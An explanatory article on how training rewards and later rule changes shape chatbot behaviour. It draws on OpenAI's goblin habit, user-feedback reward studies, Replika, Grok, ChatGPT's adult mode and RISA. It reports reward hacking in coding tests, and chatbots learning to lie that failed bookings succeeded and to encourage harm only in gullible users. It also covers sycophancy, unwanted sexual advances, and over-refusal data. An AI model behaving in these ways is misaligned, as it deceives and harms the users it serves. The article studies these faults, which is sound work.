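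Zhao and colleagues suspected that how far a trained behaviour spreads to other prompts depends on how closely those prompts resemble the model's default character. To test this, they averaged the model's activations under each prompt before fine-tuning and measured the distance from the average under the default prompt. Goblins and three other behaviours, including sycophancy, spread less when the distance was greater, with an average correlation of 0.72 for the Qwen model and 0.59 for the Llama model. They also increased the spread by first training a model to answer under a playful prompt much as it did by default. The gap between the sycophancy rate under the training prompt and the average under other prompts fell from 26 points to under 6. For goblins, the gap fell only from 62 points to 51.

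A developer could use such measurements to estimate the risk before training a new personality. However, the goblins in this experiment came from example answers rather than a reward, so it reproduces only part of what happened at OpenAI. In its reinforcement learning test, the team studied reward hacking, which here meant writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the task. An extra KL penalty that kept the model close to a reference character reduced the rate of reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt tested, and the model kept its accuracy gains.

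How training on one trait affects others is also partly predictable. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) describes training models to show one trait and measuring changes in others. The best predictor of a model's changes was how other models changed when trained on the same data with the same method, with correlations of 0.71 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.63 for GRPO. That still leaves plenty of room for surprises, and a developer would have to think of measuring the right trait, which few people would have done for goblins.

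### Removing the goblins

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned creatures less often afterwards. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out examples with creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Employees who tested GPT-5.5 in Codex immediately noticed that it mentioned goblins.

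The company then instructed Codex not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or any other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction.

If training makes a chatbot too willing to answer, a written instruction of this kind may restore most of its refusals but not all of them. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, and the share it accepted rose from 0% to 100%. A system prompt telling it to refuse them lowered the share to 26%.

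### Why did the reward favour goblins?

OpenAI writes that it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards" to metaphors with creatures. Some readers objected that this does not explain why those metaphors received high rewards.

Oks (2026) proposes in *Language models are weird for the same reason human cultures are weird* that human raters gave higher marks to answers that mentioned goblins because goblins seemed playful and nerdy. This is plausible, but OpenAI doesn't say that people gave the scores. A language model could have judged each answer against the Nerdy prompt, or a reward model could have learned the preference from earlier comparisons. The right fix depends on which happened. A company can give raters new instructions or rewrite a grader's rules, but neither would correct a preference that a reward model had already learned.

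Oks also argues more generally that a reward scores a whole answer without showing which part earned the score, so training reinforces incidental features along with useful ones. This is true of any single answer, but over many answers, training should discourage a feature unconnected to the score about as often as it reinforces it. A lasting habit therefore needs some link between creatures and high scores. The audit found such a link but didn't explain it.

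Bogdanovici, in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, points out that OpenAI also gives no absolute rates or confidence intervals, and doesn't say how much of the effect came from the Nerdy prompt, the reward, the reused data or users who imitated the model. The absolute rates matter because a rise of 175% could mean going from four mentions in a million answers to eleven. Bogdanovici also expects that a model without goblins would develop some other stylistic marker. OpenAI's figures can't be used to test this, because they cover only words the company already knew to look for.

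### Comparing the faults

| | GPT-2 run, 2019 | GPT-4o update, 2025 | Nerdy personality, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended signal | Cheerful text with no explicit content | Good answers that users also like | A playful, nerdy style |
| Actual signal | The raters' preferences in reverse | Too little restraint on agreement | Higher scores for creature words |
| Behaviour | Only explicit text | Flattery and harmful encouragement | Goblins in unrelated answers |
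| First noticed by | Researchers, after training | Some testers, then users | Users and employees |
| Time to find the fault | One training run | About three days after release began | Several months |
| Repair | Not described | New system prompt, then the earlier model | Reward removed, data filtered, instruction added |

The faults arose at different points. The GPT-2 raters had followed their instructions, but the code then reversed their judgements. The thumbs ratings may have accurately recorded what ChatGPT's users liked, but agreement gained too much influence over the total reward. With Nerdy, the reward favoured something nobody had asked for.

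A developer can look for such faults before training by scoring pairs of answers with the complete reward. Any pair with one innocent and one explicit passage would have exposed the reversed sign. Pairs of balanced and flattering answers might have exposed the GPT-4o problem, if OpenAI had included them and tested the combined changes. This check would have missed the goblins unless someone had thought to compare answers with and without creatures.

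Behaviours seem to have been discovered sooner after release when they did more damage to a conversation. Flattery could make a whole exchange unpleasant or dangerous, and users complained at once. A single mention of a goblin was harmless and sometimes charming, so the habit lasted long enough to enter the training data of a later model.

### Faults that nobody reports

OpenAI decided what to publish about all three faults. It had reason to explain the flattery and the goblins because users had already noticed them, and the GPT-2 fault arose in a research experiment. A developer has less reason to describe a fault that outsiders have not seen, particularly one that might lead to legal claims. The published cases therefore cannot show how common such faults are or which kinds occur most often.

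*The goblins are the paperclips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI caught this fault only because it involved a single noun, which is easy to find with a text search. Most effects of a misdirected reward would be less obvious, such as a small change in formatting or in how a model frames an ambiguous question. The essay concludes that the effects of rewards probably spread beyond their intended setting much more often than the known cases suggest. This is plausible, though nobody has counted the unnoticed cases.

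A change in how often a chatbot refuses requests could easily go unnoticed. Suppose a new reward raised the refusal rate for permitted love scenes from 4% to 6%. The replies would contain no strange words, and most users would see either an ordinary scene or an ordinary apology. A standard statistical calculation shows that a tester would need to send about 1,900 requests to each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large company could easily collect that many, but only if it had decided to measure refusals of love scenes.

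Developers publish some measurements of known problems. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, October 2026) cites an audit in which Anthropic scored its own models for sycophancy from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and its predecessor, Opus 5, averaged 1.77, over about 4,000 automated investigations each. Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements of sycophancy or verbal habits for the newest models in general.

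Outsiders may not know when a model has changed. Wu and colleagues report that on 25 September 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi replaced its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model with a version less prone to repeating itself, but kept the same name. Xiaomi documented the replacement two days later. If it had not, anyone who tested the service before and after that date would have unknowingly compared two different models.

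## Studies of users' own feedback as the reward

OpenAI has not published a test of how much users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the flattery that led it to withdraw the GPT-4o update. Other researchers have studied rewards based on user feedback more directly, some with real users and some with simulated ones.

A paid rater usually judges answers to someone else's request and follows written instructions, so the rater's choice indicates which answer fits those instructions better. A user wants something from the chatbot and has probably never read its content policy. The user's reaction indicates whether the answer pleased them or kept them using the product.

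Raters' and users' feedback can conflict over refusals. A rater who knows the rules can give a correct refusal the highest mark, but the person who wanted the answer has little reason to. In the user study *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), direct refusals consistently drew the most negative reactions, and reactions to partial compliance were closest to those for full compliance. When participants judged whether each response was ethically appropriate, the way the chatbot responded explained about 22% of the variation in their judgements, and the intent behind the request explained only 0.04%. A developer would learn very little from ratings like these about whether a refusal was justified.

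### Selecting answers that keep people talking

In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe an early large test on Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors or fictional characters. They used GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, and trained it further on novels and other literature because ordinary dialogue data had made its answers bland.

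The researchers labeled answers based on what users did. Under one label, an answer was engaging if the user sent at least a set number of further messages, such as one or two. Under another, it was engaging if the user did not press the button for a new answer. A third used star ratings, which the app requested for 5% of answers. The ratings were less informative because 84% of them were the maximum of four stars.

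A small reward model learned to predict the labels. The chatbot then wrote four possible answers to each message, and the app showed the one with the highest predicted engagement. This method did not retrain the chatbot, so if Chai had switched off the reward model, the chatbot would have behaved as it did before.

Irvine and colleagues assigned new users to a version of the chatbot either with or without a reward model and followed them for 30 days. The table shows the increases relative to the version without one.

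| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a new answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the best result would raise that to about 13%. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points. The label that lengthened conversations the most did the least for retention, so a company that rewards engagement still has to decide whether it wants longer conversations or higher retention.

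The paper is a company preprint with placeholders for some results, and it did not measure refusals or sexual content. Selection could still change how often users see refusals. If a chatbot refuses a request 10% of the time and refusals always score lowest, users see one only when all four candidates are refusals, which happens once in 10,000 times. If it refuses 90% of the time, they still see a refusal 66% of the time, and if it always refuses, selection makes no difference.

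The labels could also treat the same refusal differently. The first would count a refusal as engaging if the user argued with it, because the conversation continued, while the second would count it as a failure if the user asked for another answer.

### Learning which users reward harmful answers

Another risk of retraining on feedback is that the chatbot can learn to treat users differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot on answers with especially good or bad ratings.

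At first, harmful answers could win over every simulated user. In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book tickets, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and rewarded it for agreeing, so it learned to encourage them. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

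Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users reward good advice. Only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while advising everyone else properly. It did so even when it was not told that these users were gullible.

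Feedback from the other 98% of users could not prevent this because the chatbot could tell the two groups apart. Suppose harmful encouragement earns +1 from 2% of users and −1 from the rest. A chatbot that can't distinguish the groups would average −0.96 for encouraging everyone and learn to avoid it, but one that can would earn +1 each time by encouraging only the 2%. More capable models may be better at telling users apart. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that larger models flatter users more because they are better at inferring what those users believe.

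To reduce the harmful behaviour, the researchers first mixed standard safety examples into every round of training, up to 75% of the data, but this helped only slightly. They then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking. In the therapy setting, it could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through.

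Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also missed the problem. When only 2% of users rewarded harm, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original. Adding safety examples could improve its scores while the harmful behaviour remained. An auditor who sends every chatbot the same requests, with no background about the user, could miss a failure to refuse that affects only certain people.

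The experiment used simulated users, and its designers decided what those users would reward. It therefore shows what can happen if a few people reward harmful answers, but not how many people do. Users may also give misleading feedback on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) examines how someone could use feedback to change what a model tells all its users.

### Training on heart reactions

Meta has since published results from its own chatbot, Meta AI. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would add a heart, or "Love" reaction, to an answer. Users added hearts to about 0.1% of messages. The team chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be active in their second week.

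The reward model sometimes penalised correct refusals because users seldom react positively to them. Every answer without a heart reaction counted as a negative example, even a refusal that the user quietly accepted. The team tried to filter out examples that taught the reward model to score safe answers low, but this barely helped. They kept the data and relied on a separate safety reward trained on experts' comparisons.

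The researchers then trained three versions of Llama 3 70B with the same helpfulness and safety rewards but different weights on hearts:

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The heart reactions came from real users in a live comparison, with at least a million prompts for each version. The 28% rise was small in absolute terms, from 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to about 128. The safety score fell by a similar amount in both versions trained on hearts. Han and colleagues don't report how often any version refused.

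The heart reward applied only to requests from ordinary users, and the safety reward only to prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. If an ordinary user asked for a love scene that the chatbot should refuse to write, the heart reward could penalise the refusal with no safety score to offset it. The chatbot would then depend on what it had learned from the safety prompts.

The increase in "bye" came from people often adding a heart at the end of a conversation. The most heavily trained version therefore began saying goodbye even when users weren't leaving. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Chai's main label would have discouraged this, because it rewarded answers that kept the conversation going. User feedback can thus push a chatbot in opposite directions, depending on which reaction the company records.

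The gains in hearts were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. These are the main uses of companion chatbots, which serve as friends or partners, so this kind of reward might affect them especially strongly.

### Replika's votes and unwanted sexual advances

Replika, a companion chatbot from the company Luka, has learned from users' votes for years. A Replika help page lists the available reactions, including upvote, downvote, "Love" and "Offensive". In an undated post, *Creating a safe Replika experience*, Luka says it uses the votes to fine-tune Replika's language model and acknowledges that they can favour "likability over accuracy". When users upvote answers that agree with them, the model may start to agree too much.

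Other users had wanted a friend and complained that their Replikas flirted too much (Fortune, 2022). In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) later studied such complaints in Google Play Store reviews.

The researchers collected 154,315 English-language reviews from September 2017 to October 2023. After removing very short and very long ones, they used software to select the 35,105 with negative sentiment. GPT-3.5 Turbo identified 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot. Human reviewers rejected 240, leaving 800. They did not check all the reviews the model had not flagged, so the true number could be higher.

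Two researchers developed a set of 13 codes for the complaints and tested their agreement on samples before one of them coded the rest. A review could have more than one code. The codes for the incidents were:

| What the review described | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Advances that continued after objections | 177 | 22.1% |
| Unwanted sexual photos, or requests for photos | 106 | 13.2% |
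| Romantic or sexual messages followed by a sales offer | 93 | 11.6% |
| Safety features that failed | 85 | 10.6% |
| Sexual behaviour very early in the conversation | 79 | 9.9% |
| Disturbing role-play | 23 | 2.9% |
| Too little detail to classify | 317 | 39.6% |

In 111 of the same 800 reviews, users worried about privacy or about minors using the app, and in 21 they said they were minors themselves. Users had tried to stop the advances by saying no, downvoting, and choosing a relationship such as friend or brother. One wrote that the chatbot kept trying to start a relationship no matter how often they downvoted it.

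The 800 complaints make up about 0.5% of the reviews collected. They peaked at 2.97% of one month's reviews. The paper's text dates this peak to December 2023, which is after the data end, but its timeline places it in December 2022. These figures don't measure how often the chatbot made unwanted advances, because few users write reviews and unhappy users may be more likely to write them.

### What could have caused the advances

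User votes are one possible cause. Luka's chief executive said that from August 2021 Replika ran on the company's own version of GPT-2, fine-tuned on user feedback. If users who enjoyed flirting voted more often than others, their preferences could have outweighed everyone else's. For example, if 100 such users each upvoted ten flirtatious messages and 900 others each downvoted one, the model would learn from 1,000 upvotes and 900 downvotes.

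If everyone's votes train one shared model, one person's downvotes have little effect, which could also explain why downvoting seemed useless. Another Replika help page, however, tells users that their own AI learns and adapts through their votes. Namvarpour and colleagues add that feedback from Replika's main users, whom earlier research identified as young men, may produce a chatbot that suits other groups badly.

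But the chatbot could have learned to flirt without any votes. Replika says it originally trained its models on text from the open web, which contains plenty of flirting and sexual conversation. Harassment complaints increased around the time the app moved from scripted replies to more capable language models in 2020.

Luka also had a commercial reason to promote romance. Reviewers described receiving a blurred sexual image followed by an offer of a paid subscription. A fixed script could have produced that sequence, whatever the language model had learned. According to PC Gamer, Luka maintained that it had never intended the app for explicit content, while users pointed to advertisements that had promised sexual relationships. Complaints surged around September 2022, when the chatbot's avatars became able to send selfies. The selfies can't be the whole explanation, though, because Fortune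 had reported the flirting six months earlier.

The character's instructions may also have contributed. Replika classifies messages as safe, unsafe, romantic, insulting or about self-harm, and uses these labels and the user's chosen relationship to shape its answers. An error in the labels or the relationship setting could produce a romantic answer for someone who wanted a friend. Complaints from people who had chosen a brother or mentor suggest that the relationship setting did not reliably control the model.

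Reviews can't separate these causes, since a reviewer sees the message but not the votes, training text or instructions behind it. Complaints fell after Luka restricted erotic role-play in 2023, but that restriction could have blocked advances regardless of their cause. To measure the effect of the votes, Luka would need to train the same model with and without them and compare the two versions under identical settings, with the paid features switched off.

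### What users notice and raters miss

Users can also reveal refusals that a company's raters would miss. Han and colleagues argue that raters who follow a company's guidelines may not share the priorities of its chatbot's users. One Replika reviewer wanted to discuss a personal problem that was partly sexual but couldn't even mention it. Namvarpour and colleagues attribute such cases to a simple keyword system that reserved sexual topics for paying users. A rater who saw only the model's answers might never encounter this kind of block.

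User feedback can also help a developer choose between acceptable responses. The preference for partial compliance in *Let Them Down Easy!* would favour a mild love scene over a bare apology where the rules permit both. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), an experiment on chatbots that decline some questions, adding an explanation raised average satisfaction with occasional refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. But participants who received these explanations were slightly less satisfied overall than those whose chatbot never refused, so a reward based only on satisfaction would still favour never refusing.

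A developer can avoid that incentive by using feedback to test models but not to train them. Han and colleagues' reward model predicted changes in heart reactions across ten versions of Meta's chatbot that had not been trained on hearts, with a correlation of 0.95. They recommend using it for release decisions only alongside separate checks, including one for safety. Complaints about refusals could also help trained reviewers find requests that the chatbot refused but the rules allow. Complaints would be less useful for finding forbidden answers, because a user who asked for one and received it has no reason to complain.

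## Rules changed after training in products on sale

A company can learn from user complaints that its chatbot refuses the wrong requests, but retraining the model takes time. So companies under pressure from customers, regulators or the press have often started with a filter, a system prompt or an account setting. Companies have changed the rules this way in the game AI Dungeon, the companion app Replika, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT, with very different results.

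### AI Dungeon's filter

AI Dungeon is a text game in which a language model continues a story the player begins. In 2021 its maker, Latitude, ran the game on OpenAI's GPT-3. Wired reported in May of that year that some players had been generating stories about sexual encounters with children, and that OpenAI had told Latitude to act. Latitude had begun testing a filter for such passages in late April, without changing the model.

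Players soon found that the filter also interrupted innocent stories. According to Wired, mentioning an "8-year-old laptop" triggered a warning. Players also objected that Latitude's staff could read private stories that the filter had flagged. The model was still as likely as before to continue a forbidden story if the filter missed the wording.

### Replika without erotic role-play

Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika in February 2023. Companions that had joined in before began to deflect sexual messages or change the subject. Luka published little about how it made the change, but the speed of the change and the stock deflections suggest that it added a filter rather than a newly trained model.

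At about the same time, on 2 February, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing the lack of any real age check and the risks to minors and emotionally fragile people. It is unclear whether the order prompted the wider change. The authority fined Luka €5 million in 2025 after finding that the company had lacked a proper legal basis for using the data and that its age checks were still inadequate.

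Many users were distressed. In late March 2023, Luka let people who had joined before 1 February return to the 30 January version, which included erotic role-play, but didn't give newer users that choice.

In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) found that the removal made users feel their companion had become someone else. The stronger that feeling, the more users mourned the old companion and the less they valued the new one. Experiments supported this explanation. People who post about a lost companion are probably more attached than the average user, so the study is better evidence of how the harm arises than of how many people it affected.

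The same change also helped people who had never wanted a sexual companion, since complaints about unwanted advances fell afterward. An opt-in setting would have served both groups better, but Luka's partial restoration divided users by when they had joined.

### Grok's July 2025 instructions

A few lines in a system prompt can change a chatbot's behaviour as abruptly as a filter can. In early July 2025, xAI added to Grok's published system prompt an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and removed the instruction.

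In its apology four days later, xAI blamed a somewhat different cause, an update to code that ran before the language model. The update was active for 16 hours and brought back old instructions, including to be unafraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering. Grok's reply to an extremist post could therefore be extremist too. xAI said the language model itself was unaffected.

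xAI said it had found the lines responsible by removing parts of the instructions and testing again. This is a sensible method, but xAI did not publish the results, so outsiders can't tell how much the old lines and the new one each contributed. The fault and the first repair both took hours. Users were the first to see the fault because xAI had changed the instructions in a public product without catching the effect.

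### Grok's images of real people

In late 2025, X users discovered that Grok would undress people in photographs. According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), users needed only a picture and a few words to produce sexualised images of real people, including children.

The research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire". Of these, 81% showed people presenting as women and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. The 2% figure is rough because Google's Gemini model estimated the ages. Vergnolle cites an estimate of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that extrapolated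 from a sample.

X and xAI then restricted the feature in stages.

| When | Change | Layer | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 9 January 2026 | Only paying subscribers could make images through Grok's account on X | Account setting | Subscribers could continue, as could users of the separate Grok app |
| Mid-January 2026 | No editing of real people into revealing clothing through the Grok account | Filter or similar block | Some prompts still worked |
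| Mid-January 2026 | No images of real people in underwear or similar clothing on X where the law forbids them | Location setting | Users could disguise their location |
| By October 2026 | No pornography for UK users of the separate Grok service, and no explicit chat with companions such as "Ani" | Location and product settings | Not yet clear |

The mid-January wording comes from X's statement, which Storey quotes in *Ofcom welcomes Grok changes but confirms investigation into Musk's AI will continue*. X named the Grok account and "Grok in X" but did not mention the standalone service. Storey also points out that users could get around the location block with a VPN, which makes them appear to be in another country.

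Reuters tested Grok after the restrictions and found that it still generated sexualised images of people, even when told that the subjects did not consent, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. Requests that include such a statement are among the easiest of their kind to classify. The test shows that the restrictions failed to block some of these images, but not how much they reduced the total. Measuring the reduction would require repeating a count like AI Forensics' before and after each change.

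Vergnolle blames a lack of preparation. Internal documents reportedly show that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The service had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. X's three annual risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act never mentioned Grok, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle concludes that the company removed safeguards, or never built them, for the sake of speed and edginess. The motive is Vergnolle's opinion, but the missing risk assessment is documented.

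### What regulators have found so far

The UK regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January. The investigation covers X's risk assessments, its removal of illegal images and its age checks for pornography (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order internet providers to block the site.

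Nine months later, in its update of 14 October, Ofcom said it had gathered its evidence but had not decided whether X broke the law. If it thinks X did, it must first send X a provisional view and allow a reply. The investigation had already found a faulty setting that, in some circumstances, let accounts that had not proved their users were adults see pornography X had placed behind its age check. X has since changed the service. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) covers the same update, in which Ofcom was also still worried about how effectively X removes illegal hate and terrorist material.

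The European Commission's investigation of Grok was also undecided on 3 December 2026, according to Vergnolle. The Commission has fined only three companies under the Digital Services Act, including X, which it fined €120 million, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. That fine, issued in December 2025, concerned X's verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data. The Commission defends its pace by saying that its decisions have to stand up in court.

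### ChatGPT's written rules on erotica

OpenAI has moved much more slowly than xAI, and mostly in its written rules. In its first Model Spec, from May 2024, OpenAI told models not to produce material unsuitable for a professional setting, including erotica. In a comment beside the rule, it said it was exploring whether it could responsibly offer such content in age-appropriate contexts.

The February 2025 edition replaced the professional-setting test with the narrower rule behind the steamy train story. The later edition, apparently from December 2025, lets OpenAI vary some rules by product or age. If this rule is one of them, the company could use a system message to permit explicit stories for adults without changing the published rule.

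heise online's *Adult Mode* reports that Sam Altman promised on X in October 2025 to allow more adult content that December, once OpenAI had introduced age checks more fully. He mentioned erotica for verified adults and called it part of a principle to "treat adult users like adults".

### Two delays and an indefinite hold

OpenAI did not launch adult mode in December. At a briefing on GPT-5.2 that month, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, moved the date to the first quarter of 2026. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT plans to launch adult mode in early 2026* reports that OpenAI first wanted to improve its age prediction, and was testing in some countries whether its model could identify teenagers without mistaking adults for them.

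In March 2026 OpenAI postponed the launch again. It told Axios that other improvements had priority and that getting the experience right would take longer, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*. By then OpenAI planned to allow only erotic text, not pictures, audio or video. An OpenAI spokesperson described the planned product as "smut" rather than pornography, in a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Tech Times' *OpenAI Will Launch a 'Naughty' Version of ChatGPT for Adults Despite Oppositions* (2026).

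On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the mode indefinitely. One reason, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), was that OpenAI's engineers had trouble getting the models to write sexual content reliably after training them to avoid it. When the engineers added sexual material to the training data, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out.

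This account is second-hand and includes no measurements, but it fits the earlier evidence that training on one kind of request can affect others. The engineers' difficulty also explains why adding a line to the system prompt would not have been enough. An instruction can permit an explicit love scene, but the model still has to write it, and years of safety training had discouraged it from doing so.

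Thubron, in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, adds a commercial reason. OpenAI was concentrating on business products and had dropped its video app Sora the same week. Investors had also watched the reaction to Grok's images, and some, according to The Next Web, asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside".

OpenAI said it would research the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. In September 2026, A Crítica wrote that OpenAI was still studying the project, and there seem to have been no reports of a launch by early December.

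### Arguments over an adult mode

Supporters of an adult mode argue from autonomy that adults may lawfully read and write explicit fiction, and that a chatbot that refuses them applies a standard that bookshops don't. An adult mode could also reduce needless refusals of milder requests that resemble the forbidden kind. That benefit is plausible but untested, and a mode that only permitted explicit stories might leave those refusals unchanged.

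Opponents worry first about children. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's internal tests found that age prediction was wrong about 10% of the time. The effect depends on which users the system misclassifies. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 accounts belong to minors and the system misclassifies 10% of both minors and adults. Five minors would get the adult version, and 95 adults would get the version for minors. About two-thirds of the 140 accounts treated as belonging to minors would belong to adults.

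At that rate, 100 million accounts would include 500,000 minors with access to explicit chat. OpenAI could set the age model to require stronger evidence that a user is an adult, but it would then misclassify more adults. Adults can correct that mistake through an identity check, but minors misclassified as adults have no reason to report it. Requiring a document from everyone who wants explicit content would block most of these minors, but it would also mean collecting proof of identity from people about to have very private conversations.

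Whether erotica makes users more dependent on a chatbot is harder to settle. Advisers to OpenAI warned that sexual conversations could deepen unhealthy attachments, and one spoke of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI was already facing at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. Neither the warnings nor the lawsuits measure how much erotica adds to the risk. The Replika research gives some support to the concern about attachment. It also shows that users who are attached to a companion can be hurt when the company removes part of it. For a developer that is unsure of its product, starting and then stopping an adult mode could therefore be worse than never offering one.

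OpenAI went ahead with age-based restrictions, releasing ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. Seven weeks later, Common Sense Media reported that the promised safeguards were not working as described, according to Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, therefore gives the settings too much credit in arguing that the release proves OpenAI can switch harmful features off whenever it likes.

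### Limits now set by law

Companies no longer make some of these choices themselves. From 2 December 2026, EU law bans AI systems for making intimate images of real people without their consent, as well as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published in the National Law Review in July. Vergnolle doubts that a new ban will achieve more than enforcing existing rules would, since sexual images of children were already illegal and the investigation of Grok is still open.

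The ban could affect Grok immediately. X promised to block images of real people in underwear wherever such images are illegal, so a new law in one region should extend the block there without a new promise, though the block may not work.

In January 2026, the UK government announced that it would make it illegal to generate sexual images of people without their consent. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Several US states have passed or proposed laws requiring age checks for access to adult material.

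These laws concern real people, minors and access by age. They leave a developer free to decide whether its chatbot writes a love scene about two fictional adults for an adult reader. Developers can still change their rules on such scenes through product decisions, as Luka, xAI and OpenAI have done.

### A controlled test of correcting refusals at run time

None of the product cases isolates the effect of one layer, because Luka, xAI and OpenAI changed their services amid publicity, while users, models and rules were all shifting. In *RISA*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison by giving the same prompts to three small open models with and without a system that checks for mistaken refusals and mistaken answers. The models have three or four billion parameters, and their weights stayed fixed.

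RISA lets the model write its answer first and checks whether it is a refusal. It then scores the user's prompt between 0 and 1, where a high score means the model should refuse. Fixed rules handle clear cases, and a simple classifier handles the rest using the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. Chang and colleagues trained this classifier on 1,188 labelled prompts, and it abstains when the activations differ too much from those it was trained on.

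RISA intervenes only when the model's response clearly conflicts with the prompt's score. With Qwen3-4B, it replaces an answer with a fixed refusal if the prompt scores 0.70 or more. If the model refuses a prompt that scores 0.57 or less, RISA asks it to try again with some safety guidance. All other responses go to the user unchanged.

The table shows results on two sets of harmful prompts, HarmBench and Do-Not-Answer, and two sets of harmless prompts that look risky, OR-Bench and the harmless half of XSTest. Each cell lists the result without RISA first, then the result with it.

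| | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, refused | 67% → 98% | 68% → 90% | 77% → 95% |
| HarmBench, unsafe answers | 29% → 2% | 20% → 7% | 6% → 1% |
| Do-Not-Answer, refused | 50% → 94% | 63% → 86% | 55% → 92% |
| Do-Not-Answer, unsafe answers | 3% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| OR-Bench, wrongly refused | 4% → 8% | 26% → 24% | 55% → 46% |
| XSTest, wrongly refused | 4% → 14% | 12% → 15% | 7% → 13% |

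RISA made the models safer on HarmBench, Llama most of all. On Do-Not-Answer, Llama refused only half of the prompts at first, but only 3% of its replies were unsafe. Nearly all the replies that RISA replaced with refusals there must therefore have been safe already, perhaps because they gave a warning or general information. Chang and colleagues count the extra refusals as an improvement, but a developer that uses safe-completion training, which rewards safe replies of that kind, would see many of those refusals as a loss.

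Needless refusals were harder to correct. RISA selected 84 of the 107 OR-Bench prompts that Qwen3-4B had refused for a retry, and all 84 should have been answered. But with only the retries switched on, the refusal rate fell from 55% to 45%, or by about 20 of the 200 prompts. About three in four retries seem to have ended in another refusal, though this estimate is rough because a different model did the final count.

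Chang and colleagues express this as a product:

chance of correction = chance of choosing the right action × chance that the action works

When the model answers a request it should have refused, the second term is 1 because the fixed refusal always works. For a needless refusal, the second term depends on what the model writes next. With Qwen3-4B, the product for needless refusals is about 0.79 × 0.24, so RISA corrected only around 19% of them.

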